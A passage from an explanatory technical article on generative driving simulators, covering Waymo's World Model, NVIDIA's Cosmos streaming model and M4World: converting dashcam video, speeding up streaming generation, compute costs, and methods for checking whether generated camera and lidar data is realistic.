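| Pedestrians (F1) | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.137 |
| Cyclists (F1) | 0.537 | 0.428 | 0.151 |
| Traffic lights (rating, 1–3) | 1.83 | 2.24 | 1.59 |
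| Traffic signs (rating, 1–3) | 2.17 | 2.45 | 1.78 |
| Road surface matches text | 92.8% | 87.0% | 93.1% |
| Weather matches text | 90.9% | 81.0% | 89.7% |

The models follow the layout well for vehicles and poorly for pedestrians. If the numbers of missing and extra pedestrians were equal, a score of 0.386 would mean that out of 100 pedestrians in the layout, about 39 appeared where they should, 61 were missing, and another 61 appeared where the layout had none. The test may account for part of the problem, because NVIDIA took these layouts from perception software, which makes mistakes, and the network that checks the images can miss pedestrians who appear small. Even so, a simulator with this score can't yet be used for tests that depend on one pedestrian stepping out at a precise moment, unless somebody checks every scene.

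The low rating for traffic lights is also a concern, because a wrong signal changes the correct driving decision. Raters gave the whole-clip model 2.93 out of 3 for agreement between cameras on traffic lights, so a light can be consistent across views and still be depicted badly.

For lidar, NVIDIA used a different set of 91 recordings. It took every labelled object with at least 30 real returns and checked whether the generated sweep had at least 10 returns inside the same box. The whole-clip model passed for 88.5% of the objects and the streaming model for 81.6%. The threshold is low, since a car with 300 returns in the real sweep passes with only 10 in the generated one.

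Cheng and colleagues measured appearance as well as position, using a model that interprets images and text to judge the results. M4World scored 62.7% for matching an object's picture and 59.1% for matching its written description, compared with 13.4% and 11.6% for an earlier system. The earlier system's low scores are unsurprising because it controlled objects mainly with boxes. M4World's scores show that it often fails to reproduce an unusual vehicle, even when given a picture of it.

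Waymo has published no comparable figures.

### Converting a dashcam video

Waymo says the World Model can take video from any regular camera and show how the Waymo Driver would see the same scene. Its examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. For Arches, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* shows a single dashcam view as the input and several camera views and a lidar point cloud as the output. Any conversion method has to account for the differences between a dashcam and a Waymo car's sensors.

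The conversion has to account for the camera's lens, which determines the direction each pixel represents. If the true focal length is 1,000 pixels but the software uses 1,200, a car 30 metres away seems to be 36 metres away when its distance is calculated from its height in the image. An object 500 pixels from the centre seems to be 23 degrees to the side instead of 27. Many dashcams have wide lenses that bend straight lines, so the software has to estimate this distortion too.

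It also has to recover how the car moved. A test vehicle records its own speed and position, but a downloaded video usually includes neither. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) found in *Dash2Sim* that even when dashcam footage comes with GPS positions, these often place the car in a neighbouring city block. Video alone gives the shape of the path but not its size in metres.

Ghosh and colleagues get the missing scale from Google Street View. They look up panoramas taken near the dashcam's route, then search for features that appear in both the panoramas and the dashcam video, such as the corners of a building. Software uses these matches to calculate the position of every camera in arbitrary units. The locations of the panoramas are known in metres, so they fix the scale. If two panoramas are 4 units apart in the calculation and 10 metres apart in reality, one unit is 2.5 metres, and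 the same factor applies to the dashcam's path.

On a small set of recordings with known positions, the car's median position error was within 10 centimetres, and the scale was within 0.3% of the true value. The whole path could still be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the world map. This error matters when the software matches the path to a road map, but much less for lidar output, which depends on distances from the car. The method needs street imagery of the same place, and a landscape under deep snow may be hard to match with summer panoramas.

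Ghosh and colleagues applied their method to dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities and recovered 4,244 scenes with 3D positions for the road users. They checked the scenes by replaying the drives in a simulator with an independent road map. The original drivers had completed their routes without incident, so a penalty for leaving the road or hitting something in the replay probably meant an error in the recovered scene. Just over half of the scenes, 2,201, scored above the threshold of 90. The threshold is strict, because a set of difficult recordings from a fully equipped fleet scored only 85. The method produces a layout with depth rather than finished sensor data, but a generator could use that layout as a control.

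Waymo's sensors also sit in different places from a dashcam, so even straight ahead they would record surfaces that the dashcam missed. Suppose a dashcam is 1.3 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres tall is 10 metres ahead. The car hides all the road beyond it from the dashcam, but a roof sensor two metres up has a clear line over the car to the road from 40 metres onwards.

Wang and colleagues at Waymo had no large collection of matching dashcam and Waymo recordings to train their separate conversion model, so they made one. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's own drives with Gaussian splatting, then rendered each scene as a dashcam would have filmed it. They varied the lens, mounting position and tilt to imitate dashcams on the market and careless installation. They then trained the model to produce the real camera and lidar recordings from the rendered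 video. Flaws in the rendering therefore affect only the input, and the model still learns to produce realistic sensor data.

In use, the model treats the dashcam video as a ninth camera view that is already noise-free, and generates eight Waymo camera views and the lidar data around it. The model also bases each moment's output on the previous moment's, which helps an object keep its appearance when it leaves the dashcam's view. The driving simulator in *X-World 1.6* (2026) similarly turns a forward-facing internet video into matching camera views all around the car.

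### What the dashcam did not record

A camera with a 100-degree horizontal view covers about 28% of a full circle (100 ÷ 360), so at any moment about 72% of the directions in a full lidar sweep lie outside its view. In Wang and colleagues' tests, filling in those directions made a large difference to the output. They used a front-bumper camera as the input and compared the output with recordings from the car's other sensors. Two networks that only reconstruct what the input shows left large empty regions. Their images scored about 250 on a measure of difference from real images, compared with 6.5 for the generative model. The generative model's lidar output was also 13% closer to the real sweeps than the output of X-Drive, an older generator that had been adapted.

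The car's movement reduces the gap, because a model that retains earlier frames can use them for the side views. A house front 10 metres to the side of the road leaves a 100-degree view when it is about 8 metres ahead, so at 10 metres per second the camera last records it less than a second before the car draws level. Earlier frames don't help with a motorcycle approaching from behind or with traffic in a side street. Where the dashcam recorded nothing, the model can generate a typical scene but can't reproduce the real one.

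Waymo says that converting ordinary video gives the highest degree of "realism and factuality" because the simulation comes from actual footage. This is reasonable compared with a scene invented from text, because the filmed event happened and nobody has to ask whether, for example, a lorry could lose its load that way. Wang and colleagues add that people tend to record and share unusual events. The footage contains no lidar measurements, though, so even the distances to visible objects are estimates. A recording by one of Waymo's own cars, with all its cameras and lidars, is more factual than any converted video.

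The claim also holds only while the Driver stays close to the dashcam's path. If it steers around the fallen load, the simulator has to generate new views, as it does for any changed route. Whether the manoeuvre is safe depends on what is in the next lane, where the model may have invented a vehicle or left out a real one. Converted footage is therefore better for testing whether the Driver brakes for something ahead than whether it can change lanes safely.

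## How to run long simulations fast enough

An engineer can choose the weather, traffic and starting video before a simulation begins, but the car's route depends on the Waymo Driver's actions during the simulation. The simulator therefore has to generate the scene a little at a time and keep the quality steady until the test ends, using little enough compute that many tests can be run. Waymo has not explained how it made its efficient variant for long scenes, but NVIDIA has described how it turned its slow model, which generates a whole clip at once, into a fast streaming one.

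### The loop in operation

In the Cosmos streaming model, one turn of the loop covers 0.4 seconds. The driving software chooses a path, and a separate simulator moves the car along it and updates the map drawings. The model uses these drawings to generate four lidar sweeps and 12 frames for each camera. The driving software processes this sensor data and chooses the next path.

According to *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, all the drawings for a piece have to be ready before denoising starts, and instructions that arrive during denoising affect only later pieces. If a pedestrian steps out in the first frame of a piece and the driving software brakes at once, the rest of that piece still shows the car moving at its old speed. At 15 metres per second, the car travels almost six metres before the braking affects the sensor data. Shorter pieces would reduce this delay,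 but longer ones let the model generate more of a movement at once, which can improve the images.

A model that generates a 13.2-second clip all at once needs the car's whole route before it produces the first image. The Driver can't supply that route, because it chooses its path in response to the images. The simulator could use a predicted route and generate a new clip every 0.4 seconds, but it would then have to generate 33 clips to simulate 13.2 seconds of driving. Each new clip might also show a different street from the one the Driver had just seen.

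NVIDIA has demonstrated the loop in its other driving simulator, OmniDreams, where a driving model called Alpamayo 1 steers through a street that the simulator generates in real time.

### How errors build up

A streaming model continues from its own output, so it also continues from its own mistakes. If it places a parked car slightly too far to the left, the next piece starts from the wrong position and may add another error. A simplified formula shows what happens over many pieces:

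new error = *a* × old error + *e*

Here *e* is the error that each piece adds, and *a* is the proportion of the old error that carries over. One minute of driving contains 150 pieces. If each piece adds one centimetre and all of the old error carries over (*a* = 1), the parked car is 1.5 metres out of place after a minute. If the model exaggerates the old error by 2% each time (*a* = 1.02), the car is about nine metres out. If the model corrects 10% of the old error each time (*a* = 0.9), the error never exceeds 10 centimetres.

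New information from outside the model helps with this correction. The map drawings show where the lanes and vehicles should be in every piece, but not the colour of a house or the texture of a wall. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* similarly uses its 3D reconstruction as a fixed reference that limits drift.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to correct its own errors. The model learns to continue recordings from real images and lidar sweeps, but in a simulation it has to continue from generated ones, which contain flaws absent from its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Xiaomi's developers blame it for the gradual drift of streaming models.

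### What Waymo says about its efficient variant

Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, but that the efficient variant runs them with a "dramatic reduction in compute" while remaining realistic. Its examples include a drive past a stopped vehicle on a freeway with fast traffic, a drive up a steep street among motorcyclists, and an SUV making a U-turn. The clips play at four times normal speed, which makes long scenes easier to watch but brief flicker harder to notice.

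The wrong-way driver clip at the top of the announcement is the real-time demonstration. According to its caption, the generated part comes from "an efficient real-time Waymo World Model". Switching from recorded to generated data lets a test start in a situation a real car met, then continue differently if the Driver makes another choice.

Waymo doesn't explain how the handover from recorded to generated data works, but a streaming model can treat the last recorded images and lidar sweeps as its own earlier output. NVIDIA prepared its streaming model for this by starting 30% of the training clips with a few real images and sweeps.

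Waymo gives no frame rate, hardware, cost or maximum length for the efficient variant. It also doesn't say how many cameras and lidars the real-time demonstration covered, which greatly affects the computation required. Genie 3 was limited to a few minutes of interaction when Google DeepMind announced it, and Waymo hasn't said whether its variant can run longer.

### How NVIDIA made its model faster

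NVIDIA started from its finished whole-clip model and trained it further in three steps.

NVIDIA restricted the whole-clip model so that each 0.4-second piece can draw only on itself and earlier pieces. It then trained the model for 3,200 updates to continue recorded drives. The resulting model can work in a loop, but it is still slow and has not been trained to handle its own mistakes.

**Generation is faster with four denoising steps.** *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that denoising time grows in proportion to the number of steps. In NVIDIA's comparison of the training stages, the slower models used 35 steps. Each step combined two predictions, one of them made with a substitute prompt, to make the output follow the instructions more closely. The slower models therefore made 70 predictions for each piece, while the fast model makes four.

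NVIDIA used distillation, training a fast model to imitate a slow one. The fast model learns to predict the same clean latent from any point on the slow model's path from noise to that latent. Skipping steps without this training would leave the scene as blurred as the slow model's early predictions.

In the earlier example, a latent number has a clean value of 0.8 and a random value of −0.4. Suppose the fast model starts from −0.4 and estimates a clean value of 0.6. The slow model then removes a quarter of the noise, which moves the number to −0.1. From there, the fast model estimates 0.7. Training pushes the first estimate towards the second. With no noise left, the fast model must return the number unchanged, so accuracy at low noise gradually spreads to noisier starting points. This training took 900 updates.

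During this step, the model still generated continuations of recorded drives. He and colleagues warn that this kind of distillation mainly saves time and is usually not enough for long, continuous generation.

In the last training step, the fast model generates a sequence piece by piece, each time continuing from its own output. The sequence soon differs from any recording, so there is no correct next frame to compare it with. NVIDIA therefore checks whether the sequence as a whole resembles the output of the whole-clip model.

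The check uses the whole-clip model, with its weights frozen, and a copy of it that keeps training on the fast model's output. The copy learns what that output typically looks like. The software adds noise to the generated sequence, and both networks estimate the clean version. If the whole-clip model estimates 0.7 for some number and the copy estimates 0.6, the fast model's values are typically too low there, and training pushes them up. Once the fast model's output resembles the whole-clip model's, the two estimates agree and the correction disappears.

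The fast model received 250 of these updates on 3.1-second sequences and 50 on 13.2-second sequences. The copy received five updates for every one the fast model received, to keep up with its changes. NVIDIA reports that too few updates left faulty objects, some of them floating, while too many made the video flicker. It chose the number by measuring quality and looking at the results, so a developer with a different model would probably have to find the right number again.

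NVIDIA compared the models after each step on 50 scenes of 10 seconds, with seven cameras. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Denoising steps | Difference from real images | Difference from real video | Mismatch between cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip model | 35 | 40.6 | 353 | 2.87 |
| Restricted to the past | 35 | 57.1 | 552 | 4.73 |
| Cut to four steps | 4 | 75.3 | 767 | 7.55 |
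| Trained on its own output (3.1 seconds) | 4 | 48.9 | 507 | 2.97 |
| Trained on its own output (13.2 seconds) | 4 | 45.7 | 435 | 2.80 |

The first two changes made the images worse, and cutting the number of steps raised the mismatch between cameras to more than double the whole-clip model's. Training the fast model on its own output recovered most of the lost quality, but its lidar data remained less accurate than the whole-clip model's.

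### Speed and cost

To keep up with real time at 30 frames per second, the Cosmos streaming model has to generate each 12-frame piece within 400 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured its speed on GB200 chips, with camera images of 832 × 480 pixels. The last column of the table follows from the number of GPUs and the frame rate.

| Output | GPUs | Time per piece | Frames per second | GPU-hours per simulated hour |
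|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 camera | 1 | 364 ms | 32.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 cameras | 1 | 1,166 ms | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 cameras | 8 | 483 ms | 24.6 | 9.8 |
| 7 cameras | 16 | 609 ms | 19.5 | 24.6 |
| 7 cameras and lidar | 16 | 701 ms | 16.7 | 28.7 |

With seven cameras and lidar, the model runs at little more than half the required speed. Doubling the number of GPUs from 16 to 32 did not clearly speed it up. The GPUs have to exchange data constantly because each sensor's output depends on the others, and with 16 GPUs this exchange already took up 54% of their working time.

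Reducing the number of denoising steps further would save only limited time, because preparing the map drawings and storing the finished piece for later use each take about as long as two to four denoising steps. NVIDIA measured these speeds in a single residential scene with prepared controls, and notes that responding to new instructions takes additional preparation time.

The cost of a large test programme follows from these figures:

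GPU-hours per simulated hour = 16 × 30 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 28.7

simulated hours = 1,000,000 miles ÷ 25 miles per hour = 40,000

total = 40,000 × 28.7 ≈ 1.15 million GPU-hours

A million simulated miles at an average of 25 mph would therefore occupy about 131 GPUs for a year, not counting the computers that run the driving software. This calculation illustrates how much computing NVIDIA's system needs. It is not an estimate for Waymo, whose model, chips and image resolution are unknown. A sixth-generation Waymo car has 13 cameras and four lidars, which would require more computing if the simulator had to imitate them all.

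At this rate, generating sensor data for billions of miles would take a huge amount of GPU time. Short tests of selected situations would take far less. A 20-second scene would take about 0.16 GPU-hours, so a million such scenes would take about 160,000 GPU-hours. Waymo has not said how many of its simulated miles use generated camera and lidar data.

Many tests don't need to run in real time. If the driving software can wait, the simulator can pause its clock while it generates the next part of the simulation, and a slow model only makes the test take longer. The simulator must run in real time when a person is steering or when the test includes car hardware that can't pause.

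Running slower can also save money. In NVIDIA's measurements, simulating four cameras took 2.9 GPU-hours per simulated hour on one GPU but 9.8 on eight, because splitting the work adds communication and other overhead. A company that wants many results overnight could run many slow simulations side by side, since the cost per simulated hour matters more in that case than whether each simulation runs in real time.

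### Keeping a long simulation stable

Storing everything a model has generated would make each new piece slower to generate than the last. The Cosmos streaming model therefore keeps only the opening of the scene, which preserves the general appearance, and the latest 0.4 seconds, which show how things are moving. When NVIDIA tested larger memories on 94 videos of about one minute each, keeping more of the recent past made the images less realistic and the cameras less consistent with each other, even though the model had trained on sequences of up to 13.2 seconds.

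Because of this short memory, the model has no direct record of a shopfront it generated a minute earlier. If the car drives around a block, the map can put the road and traffic signs back in the same places, but the shop may look different the second time. This hardly matters when testing a single junction, but it could matter if the driving software compares a place with what it recorded there before.

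NVIDIA also ran the streaming model continuously for an hour, or about 9,000 pieces, in each of two driving scenes. Its measures of image quality, consistency over time and agreement between cameras showed no lasting decline. This is a strong result for a model that trained on sequences of 13.2 seconds at most, but the test was easier than an hour of real driving:

- The map drawings and captions repeated in a cycle, so the model kept returning to the same situations instead of meeting new streets.
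- No driving software was choosing the route, so the test did not show what happens when generated images influence the car's next action.
- The published curves cover only the cameras, which leaves the stability of the lidar data over an hour unknown.
- NVIDIA says that the appearance of objects and the realism of their physical behaviour can still get worse in long runs. Average image scores can miss such faults, for example if one car slowly turns into another.

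M4World, the streaming model by Cheng and colleagues, has also generated camera video for a full minute. Its developers used nearly the same method as NVIDIA. They converted a whole-clip model into one that uses only the past, then reduced it to four denoising steps and trained it on its own output. They then added training on 60-second sequences. The model generates each sequence in short clips, continuing from its own earlier output, and trains on each clip in turn. This exposes it to the errors that build up late in a simulation, which 13-second sequences may not contain.

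Cheng and colleagues also found flicker between consecutive pieces of video. They reduced it, without further training, by feeding the last frame of each finished piece back into the network as an extra input for the next. They included ordinary denoising of real recordings in about 10% of the updates on the model's own output, which helped keep the background from deteriorating.

M4World is slower than the Cosmos model, but it ran on fewer, older chips. With six cameras and one lidar on eight A100 GPUs, it generates 2.3 frames per second at 424 × 800 pixels. Its recordings have 10 frames per second, so one simulated hour takes about 35 GPU-hours (8 × 10 ÷ 2.3). It reaches 7 frames per second at 224 × 400 pixels, which is still slower than real time, and only 0.7 frames per second at its highest resolution. Its lidar covers 120 degrees in front of the car, while NVIDIA's covers the full circle.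 Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested M4World with driving software in the loop and list this as future work.

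## How to check that generated sensor data is realistic

A simulator that runs quickly and stays stable for an hour can still generate data that real sensors would never record. Waymo's announcement does little to rule this out for the World Model, because it consists of demonstrations. The Decoder noted that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations alongside the demonstrations. A good clip shows that the model can generate a convincing scene, but not how often it does so, or whether the Waymo Driver would react to that scene as it would on the road.

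### Waymo's case for the simulator

Waymo argues that road driving cannot produce rare events on demand and that recordings do not change in response to what the Waymo Driver does. In August 2026, Waymo said closed-loop simulation gives "the most realistic assessment", but it was comparing such simulation with replayed recordings, not comparing generated sensor data with real data.

In a December 2025 post, Waymo also described how it uses simulation before a release. The Critic flags poor driving on real trips. Waymo then generates better responses to the same situations, trains the Driver on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fix works. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after applying its safety framework and finding no unreasonable risk. Waymo also says in the post that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations a driverless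 car meets.

By August, the Critic was reviewing tens of billions of simulated miles, as well as the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week. These numbers show how heavily Waymo relies on simulation, but they don't measure how closely the simulated sensor data matches real data.

Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The simulator carries a similar risk because, in the 2025 design, it comes from the same Foundation Model as the Driver and the Critic. If that model underestimated how often wet asphalt produces no lidar return, the simulator might leave out those gaps and the Critic might not detect the error. The World Model starts from Genie 3 instead, which may reduce its overlap with the other two. Real recordings are a better reference because they don't depend on any of these models.

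*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term simulation-to-reality gap for any difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. The gap can be in the sensor data, in the behaviour of other road users, or in the car's own movement and timing. Developers can measure the sensor part in several ways, but the easiest methods are the least informative about how the Driver will behave.

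### Judging by appearance

People can quickly spot a car that melts into its neighbour or a traffic cone that floats. For *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, NVIDIA asked people to rate the overall quality of 319 generated scenes per model. A score of 3 meant the video was realistic, clean and stable. A score of 2 allowed small faults such as a brief flicker. Any physically impossible event, however short, reduced the score to 1. Two people rated each video, and a third settled disagreements.

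The whole-clip model averaged 1.72, NVIDIA's older Cosmos-Transfer2.5 averaged 1.65, and the streaming model averaged 1.39. At least 61% of the streaming model's videos must have received the lowest score, because even if none received a 3, at most 39% could have received a 2. The same calculation gives at least 28% for the whole-clip model. The scale is strict, but two cars that briefly merge into one could confuse driving software.

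Software can also score appearance, but a video can evidently be sharp and clean while showing the wrong scene. NVIDIA used DOVER, a network that estimates a video's technical quality, to compare its streaming model's training stages. The whole-clip model scored 7.47, and the version just cut to four denoising steps scored 7.49, even though the faster version did much worse on resemblance to real images and on agreement between cameras.

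Appearance is an even weaker guide for lidar. If a generator made every distance 3% too long, a car 30 metres away would appear at 30.9 metres. The point cloud would look normal, so nobody could find the error without comparing those distances with a measurement.

### Statistical similarity to real sweeps

Another kind of check compares a large set of generated sweeps with a large set of real ones. NVIDIA first converts the real sweeps to the same grid as the generated ones, so differences in resolution don't affect the scores.

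NVIDIA's main measure of overall similarity is a Fréchet distance. A network called Utonia, trained on point clouds, turns each sweep into a list of numbers, or features, that describe its shapes. The Fréchet distance then compares the features of the two sets:

distance = |*m*₁ − *m*₂|² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average features of the real and generated sweeps, *C*₁ and *C*₂ describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table of numbers. With one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If a feature has an average of 5 and a spread of 2 in real sweeps, and 6 and 1.5 in generated ones, the distance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A lower distance is better, and its units have no physical meaning.

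A second measure compares where the points lie on a map. Software divides the area within 100 metres of the car in each direction into two-metre squares and counts the returns in each. If *P* is a square's share of the real points, *Q* its share of the generated points and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

distance = √(½ Σ *P* log(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q* ÷ *M*))

where Σ adds up the results for all squares. It is zero if the two maps are identical. NVIDIA calculates it once for all recordings pooled together and once for each recording separately. Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose that one street has a wall on the left and another has a wall on the right, and the generator swaps them. The pooled maps still match perfectly, but the separate ones don't.

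NVIDIA also measures how much the scene changes from one sweep to the next. It aligns consecutive sweeps using the car's real movement and calculates the Chamfer distance between them. It then divides this distance by the same figure for real sweeps. A ratio above 1 means the generated surfaces shift or flicker too much.

NVIDIA tested the lidar output of its Cosmos models on 91 recordings and compared it with LidarVerse's. The Cosmos models generated 99 sweeps, while NVIDIA ran LidarVerse for 21 sweeps and for 116.

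| Measure | Best value | Whole-clip model | Streaming model | LidarVerse, 21 sweeps | LidarVerse, 116 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Low | 12.8 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 44.8 |
| Map difference, pooled | Low | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| Map difference, separate | Low | 0.220 | 0.277 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Change between sweeps | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Change between sweeps, vehicles only | 1 | 2.53 | 3.59 | 2.51 | 3.73 |
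| Object support recall | High | 0.885 | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.788 |
| Detection F1 | High | 0.237 | 0.188 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

The whole-clip model scores best on every measure except the change in vehicles between sweeps, where the shorter LidarVerse run is slightly better. Even so, a generated vehicle's shape changes about two and a half times as much between sweeps as a real vehicle's. Driving software that estimates speed from successive sweeps could misread these changes as movement.

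The streaming model produces considerably worse lidar than the whole-clip model. Its Fréchet distance is 57% higher, and its vehicles are less stable. NVIDIA's pictures of the same scenes also show more scattered returns and less distinct object edges. The streaming model's scores matter more for closed-loop tests because it is the one that can run in a loop with driving software.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence of realism. It is not independent, because NVIDIA researchers also helped to build LidarVerse. It also lacks a baseline, which NVIDIA could have supplied by splitting its real sweeps into two sets and measuring the distance between them. A score of 12.8 would be excellent if that distance were 10, but would leave a large gap if it were 1.

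The map and Fréchet scores also give small objects very little weight. A distant pedestrian might produce 30 returns on a grid of 230,400 cells, so the scores would hardly change if the generator left that person out. A test often depends on one small part of a street like this, even though the scores can show that a simulator generates typical streets.

### Agreement between camera and lidar

The generated images can be checked against the generated lidar without a real recording. Software can calculate where each lidar point should appear in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead of the camera and two metres to the left should appear 100 pixels left of the image centre. If the lidar places the edge of a car at that point but the image shows it 110 pixels left of the centre, they differ by about 20 centimetres.

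This check is good at finding sideways errors but poor at finding wrong distances. If the camera and lidar were at the same point, moving a return along its beam would not change its position in the image. With the camera one metre to the side, a return at 20 metres appears 1,000 × 1 ÷ 20 = 50 pixels from where a very distant return on the same beam would appear, and a return at 22 metres appears about 45 pixels from it. A two-metre error in distance therefore moves the point by less than five pixels.

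Generated camera and lidar data should disagree as much as real recordings do, so perfect agreement would also be suspicious. Real camera and lidar data differ where there is glass, and the two sensors record at slightly different moments. If a car crosses at 20 metres per second and the camera records it 0.05 seconds after the lidar, its position differs by a metre between the two recordings.

NVIDIA measures agreement between its cameras by matching points in overlapping images, but none of the metrics it defines directly compares generated images with generated lidar. Wang and colleagues at Waymo show examples from their dashcam converter in which lidar points line up with signs, road markings and vehicles, but report no score for the alignment.

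### Running an object detector on generated data

An object detector is a network that finds cars, people and other road users in sensor data. Running one on generated sweeps tests whether software can recognise the objects in them, which matters more for a driving test than whether the objects look convincing to people.

The last two rows of NVIDIA's table cover individual objects. Object support recall measures only how often enough returns fall inside a labelled object's box. The whole-clip model scored 0.885, so it usually puts enough returns in the right place, but they could have the wrong shape. Detection F1 is stricter. NVIDIA ran a trained detector, PointPillars, on the generated sweeps and counted a detection as correct if it had the right object type and its centre was within three metres of the labelled object's centre on the ground plane.

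The whole-clip model scored 0.237. If the numbers of missed and false detections were equal, the detector would have found about 24 of every 100 labelled objects. NVIDIA does not give the same detector's score on the real sweeps, and it may perform poorly with this lidar or on distant objects even in real data. The generated sweeps would be almost as good as the real ones if the detector scored 0.25 on real data, but would have lost most of what it needs if it scored 0.70.

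The streaming model's results show why developers need this check as well as the statistical ones. Its Fréchet distance is 40% lower than the shorter LidarVerse run's and 55% lower than the longer run's, so its sweeps resemble real ones more closely overall. But the objects in them are no easier to detect, since its detection score of 0.188 is slightly below the scores of both runs.

Wang and colleagues compared detections in real and generated data more directly. They took a vehicle detector trained on real lidar and a network that labels every part of an image, and ran both on generated data without retraining either. They report comparable results on real and generated data, but show only example pictures and give no detection rates. Their test set of 1,000 three-second recordings would allow a numerical comparison because it includes the real sensor data.

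Such a comparison should go object by object. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in the real sweeps and 90 in the generated ones. If it misses a different 10 each time, its results differ for as many as 20 pedestrians, even though the totals match. Finding 99 in the generated sweeps would also be a problem, because it would indicate that the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to detect, for example by leaving out the gaps that dark clothing causes in lidar data.

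A detector may also ignore data that the Waymo Driver relies on, such as lidar intensity or second returns. Waymo could reduce this problem by using the Driver's own perception software, but the Driver might still drive differently on real and generated data even if the detections were identical.

### Comparing the Driver's behaviour

The strongest check uses the complete Driver. An engineer takes a recorded drive that the World Model did not train on, generates a copy with the same route and traffic, and runs the same Driver software on both. The engineer then compares the path and speed the Driver plans at each moment.

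Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and the Driver is travelling at 15 metres per second. It plans to brake at 2 metres per second squared when given the real data, and at 1.5 when given the generated data. The stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × braking), which is 56 metres with the real data and 75 metres with the generated data. A small difference in the sensor data could therefore affect whether the simulated car hits the lorry.

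The engineer also needs to know how much the plans vary when the data stays the same. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that repeated runs of the same simulation can end differently, which makes the gap harder to measure. The comparison also needs enough drives. If 300 pairs show no serious difference, the true rate of such differences could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300, at the usual 95% confidence level), so 300 pairs are too few for software that makes serious mistakes far less often than that.

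Once the Driver controls the car, the sensor data is only one source of error. *HelloWorld* distinguishes a model that generates sensor data interactively from a validated driving loop, which also needs correct vehicle movement, traffic that reacts, and measurements taken while the driving software is in control. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, it could stop in time when the real car would not, even if the generated images are perfect copies of real ones.

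*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared hundreds of tests, with matching road layouts and obstacle positions, in pure simulation, two hybrid set-ups and the real world. Pure simulation understated how much real driving varies because the simulated vehicle moved too perfectly. One hybrid set-up used a physical vehicle, which made the movement more realistic but left the weaknesses of the simulated sensor data. The other inserted virtual obstacles into real sensor data and gave the most realistic input. The study did not test the World Model, but it shows that better camera and lidar data would close only part of the gap between simulation and real driving.

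Robotaxi companies already collect much of the real data they need for such comparisons. Each new version of Baidu's driving software covers more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator on board before it carries passengers, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). For each version, Baidu could record how often its simulator predicts hard braking or a near-collision, then compare the predictions with the road results. This would work for common events, but an event that happens once per million kilometres has only about a 50% chance of occurring during those tests.

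Waymo could also test the World Model on known failures. It recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June because they might enter closed work zones at speed, according to DoNews' Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). Waymo could rebuild the recorded incidents in the World Model and run the old software in them. If the software made the same mistake, the simulation would have reproduced whatever caused it, but if the software stopped safely every time, the simulation would be missing something important.

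The recalls don't show that the World Model is unrealistic. DoNews points out that a car may enter a work zone because it fails to recognise the closure, or because it recognises it but prioritises avoiding another hazard. Waymo may also never have simulated the situation.

### NVIDIA's robot test

NVIDIA ran a small closed-loop test similar to a comparison of driving behaviour, but with a robot instead of a car. It trained control software, called a policy, on 402 demonstrations of a real robot picking up an apple and putting it on a plate. It then ran the policy on a simulated humanoid robot in a conventional physics simulator.

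In one version of the test, the policy received images from ordinary rendering software. In the other, it received more lifelike images that a Cosmos model generated from the simulator's depth measurements. This Cosmos model was related to the driving models but handled only a single camera and no lidar. Only the images differed between the two versions; the physics, starting positions and policy were the same. NVIDIA repeated the comparison at six stages of the policy's training, using the same 32 starting positions each time.

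| Policy training steps | Successes with conventional images | Successes with generated images | Difference in percentage points | Starts with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17 of 32 | 20 of 32 | +9.4 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 16 of 32 | 12 of 32 | −12.5 | 8 |
| 15,000 | 22 of 32 | 27 of 32 | +15.6 | 9 |
| 20,000 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 32 | −9.4 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 18 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 0.0 | 10 |
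| 40,000 | 17 of 32 | 19 of 32 | +6.3 | 10 |

NVIDIA emphasises the result at 15,000 steps, where generated images raised the success rate from 68.8% to 84.4%. It had adjusted the text prompt for those images using the same policy and starts, so the result may partly reflect that tuning, and NVIDIA labels the results accordingly. When it changed the plate's colour to red, generated images lowered the number of successes from 22 to 19.

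The differences could also be due to chance. If about 10 of a stage's 32 starts have different outcomes with the two kinds of image, and each is equally likely to favour either kind, the totals will typically differ by about √10, or 3 successes out of 32, which is 10 percentage points. Over all six stages, the policy succeeded about equally often, 117 times out of 192 with generated images and 114 times with conventional ones.

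Although the totals were similar, the policy succeeded with one kind of image and failed with the other in 59 of the 192 comparisons (31%). At 30,000 steps, the totals were identical, but 10 of the 32 starts led to different outcomes. NVIDIA does not report how often two runs with the same kind of image would have different outcomes, so some of this variation may come from the policy and the simulator rather than the images.

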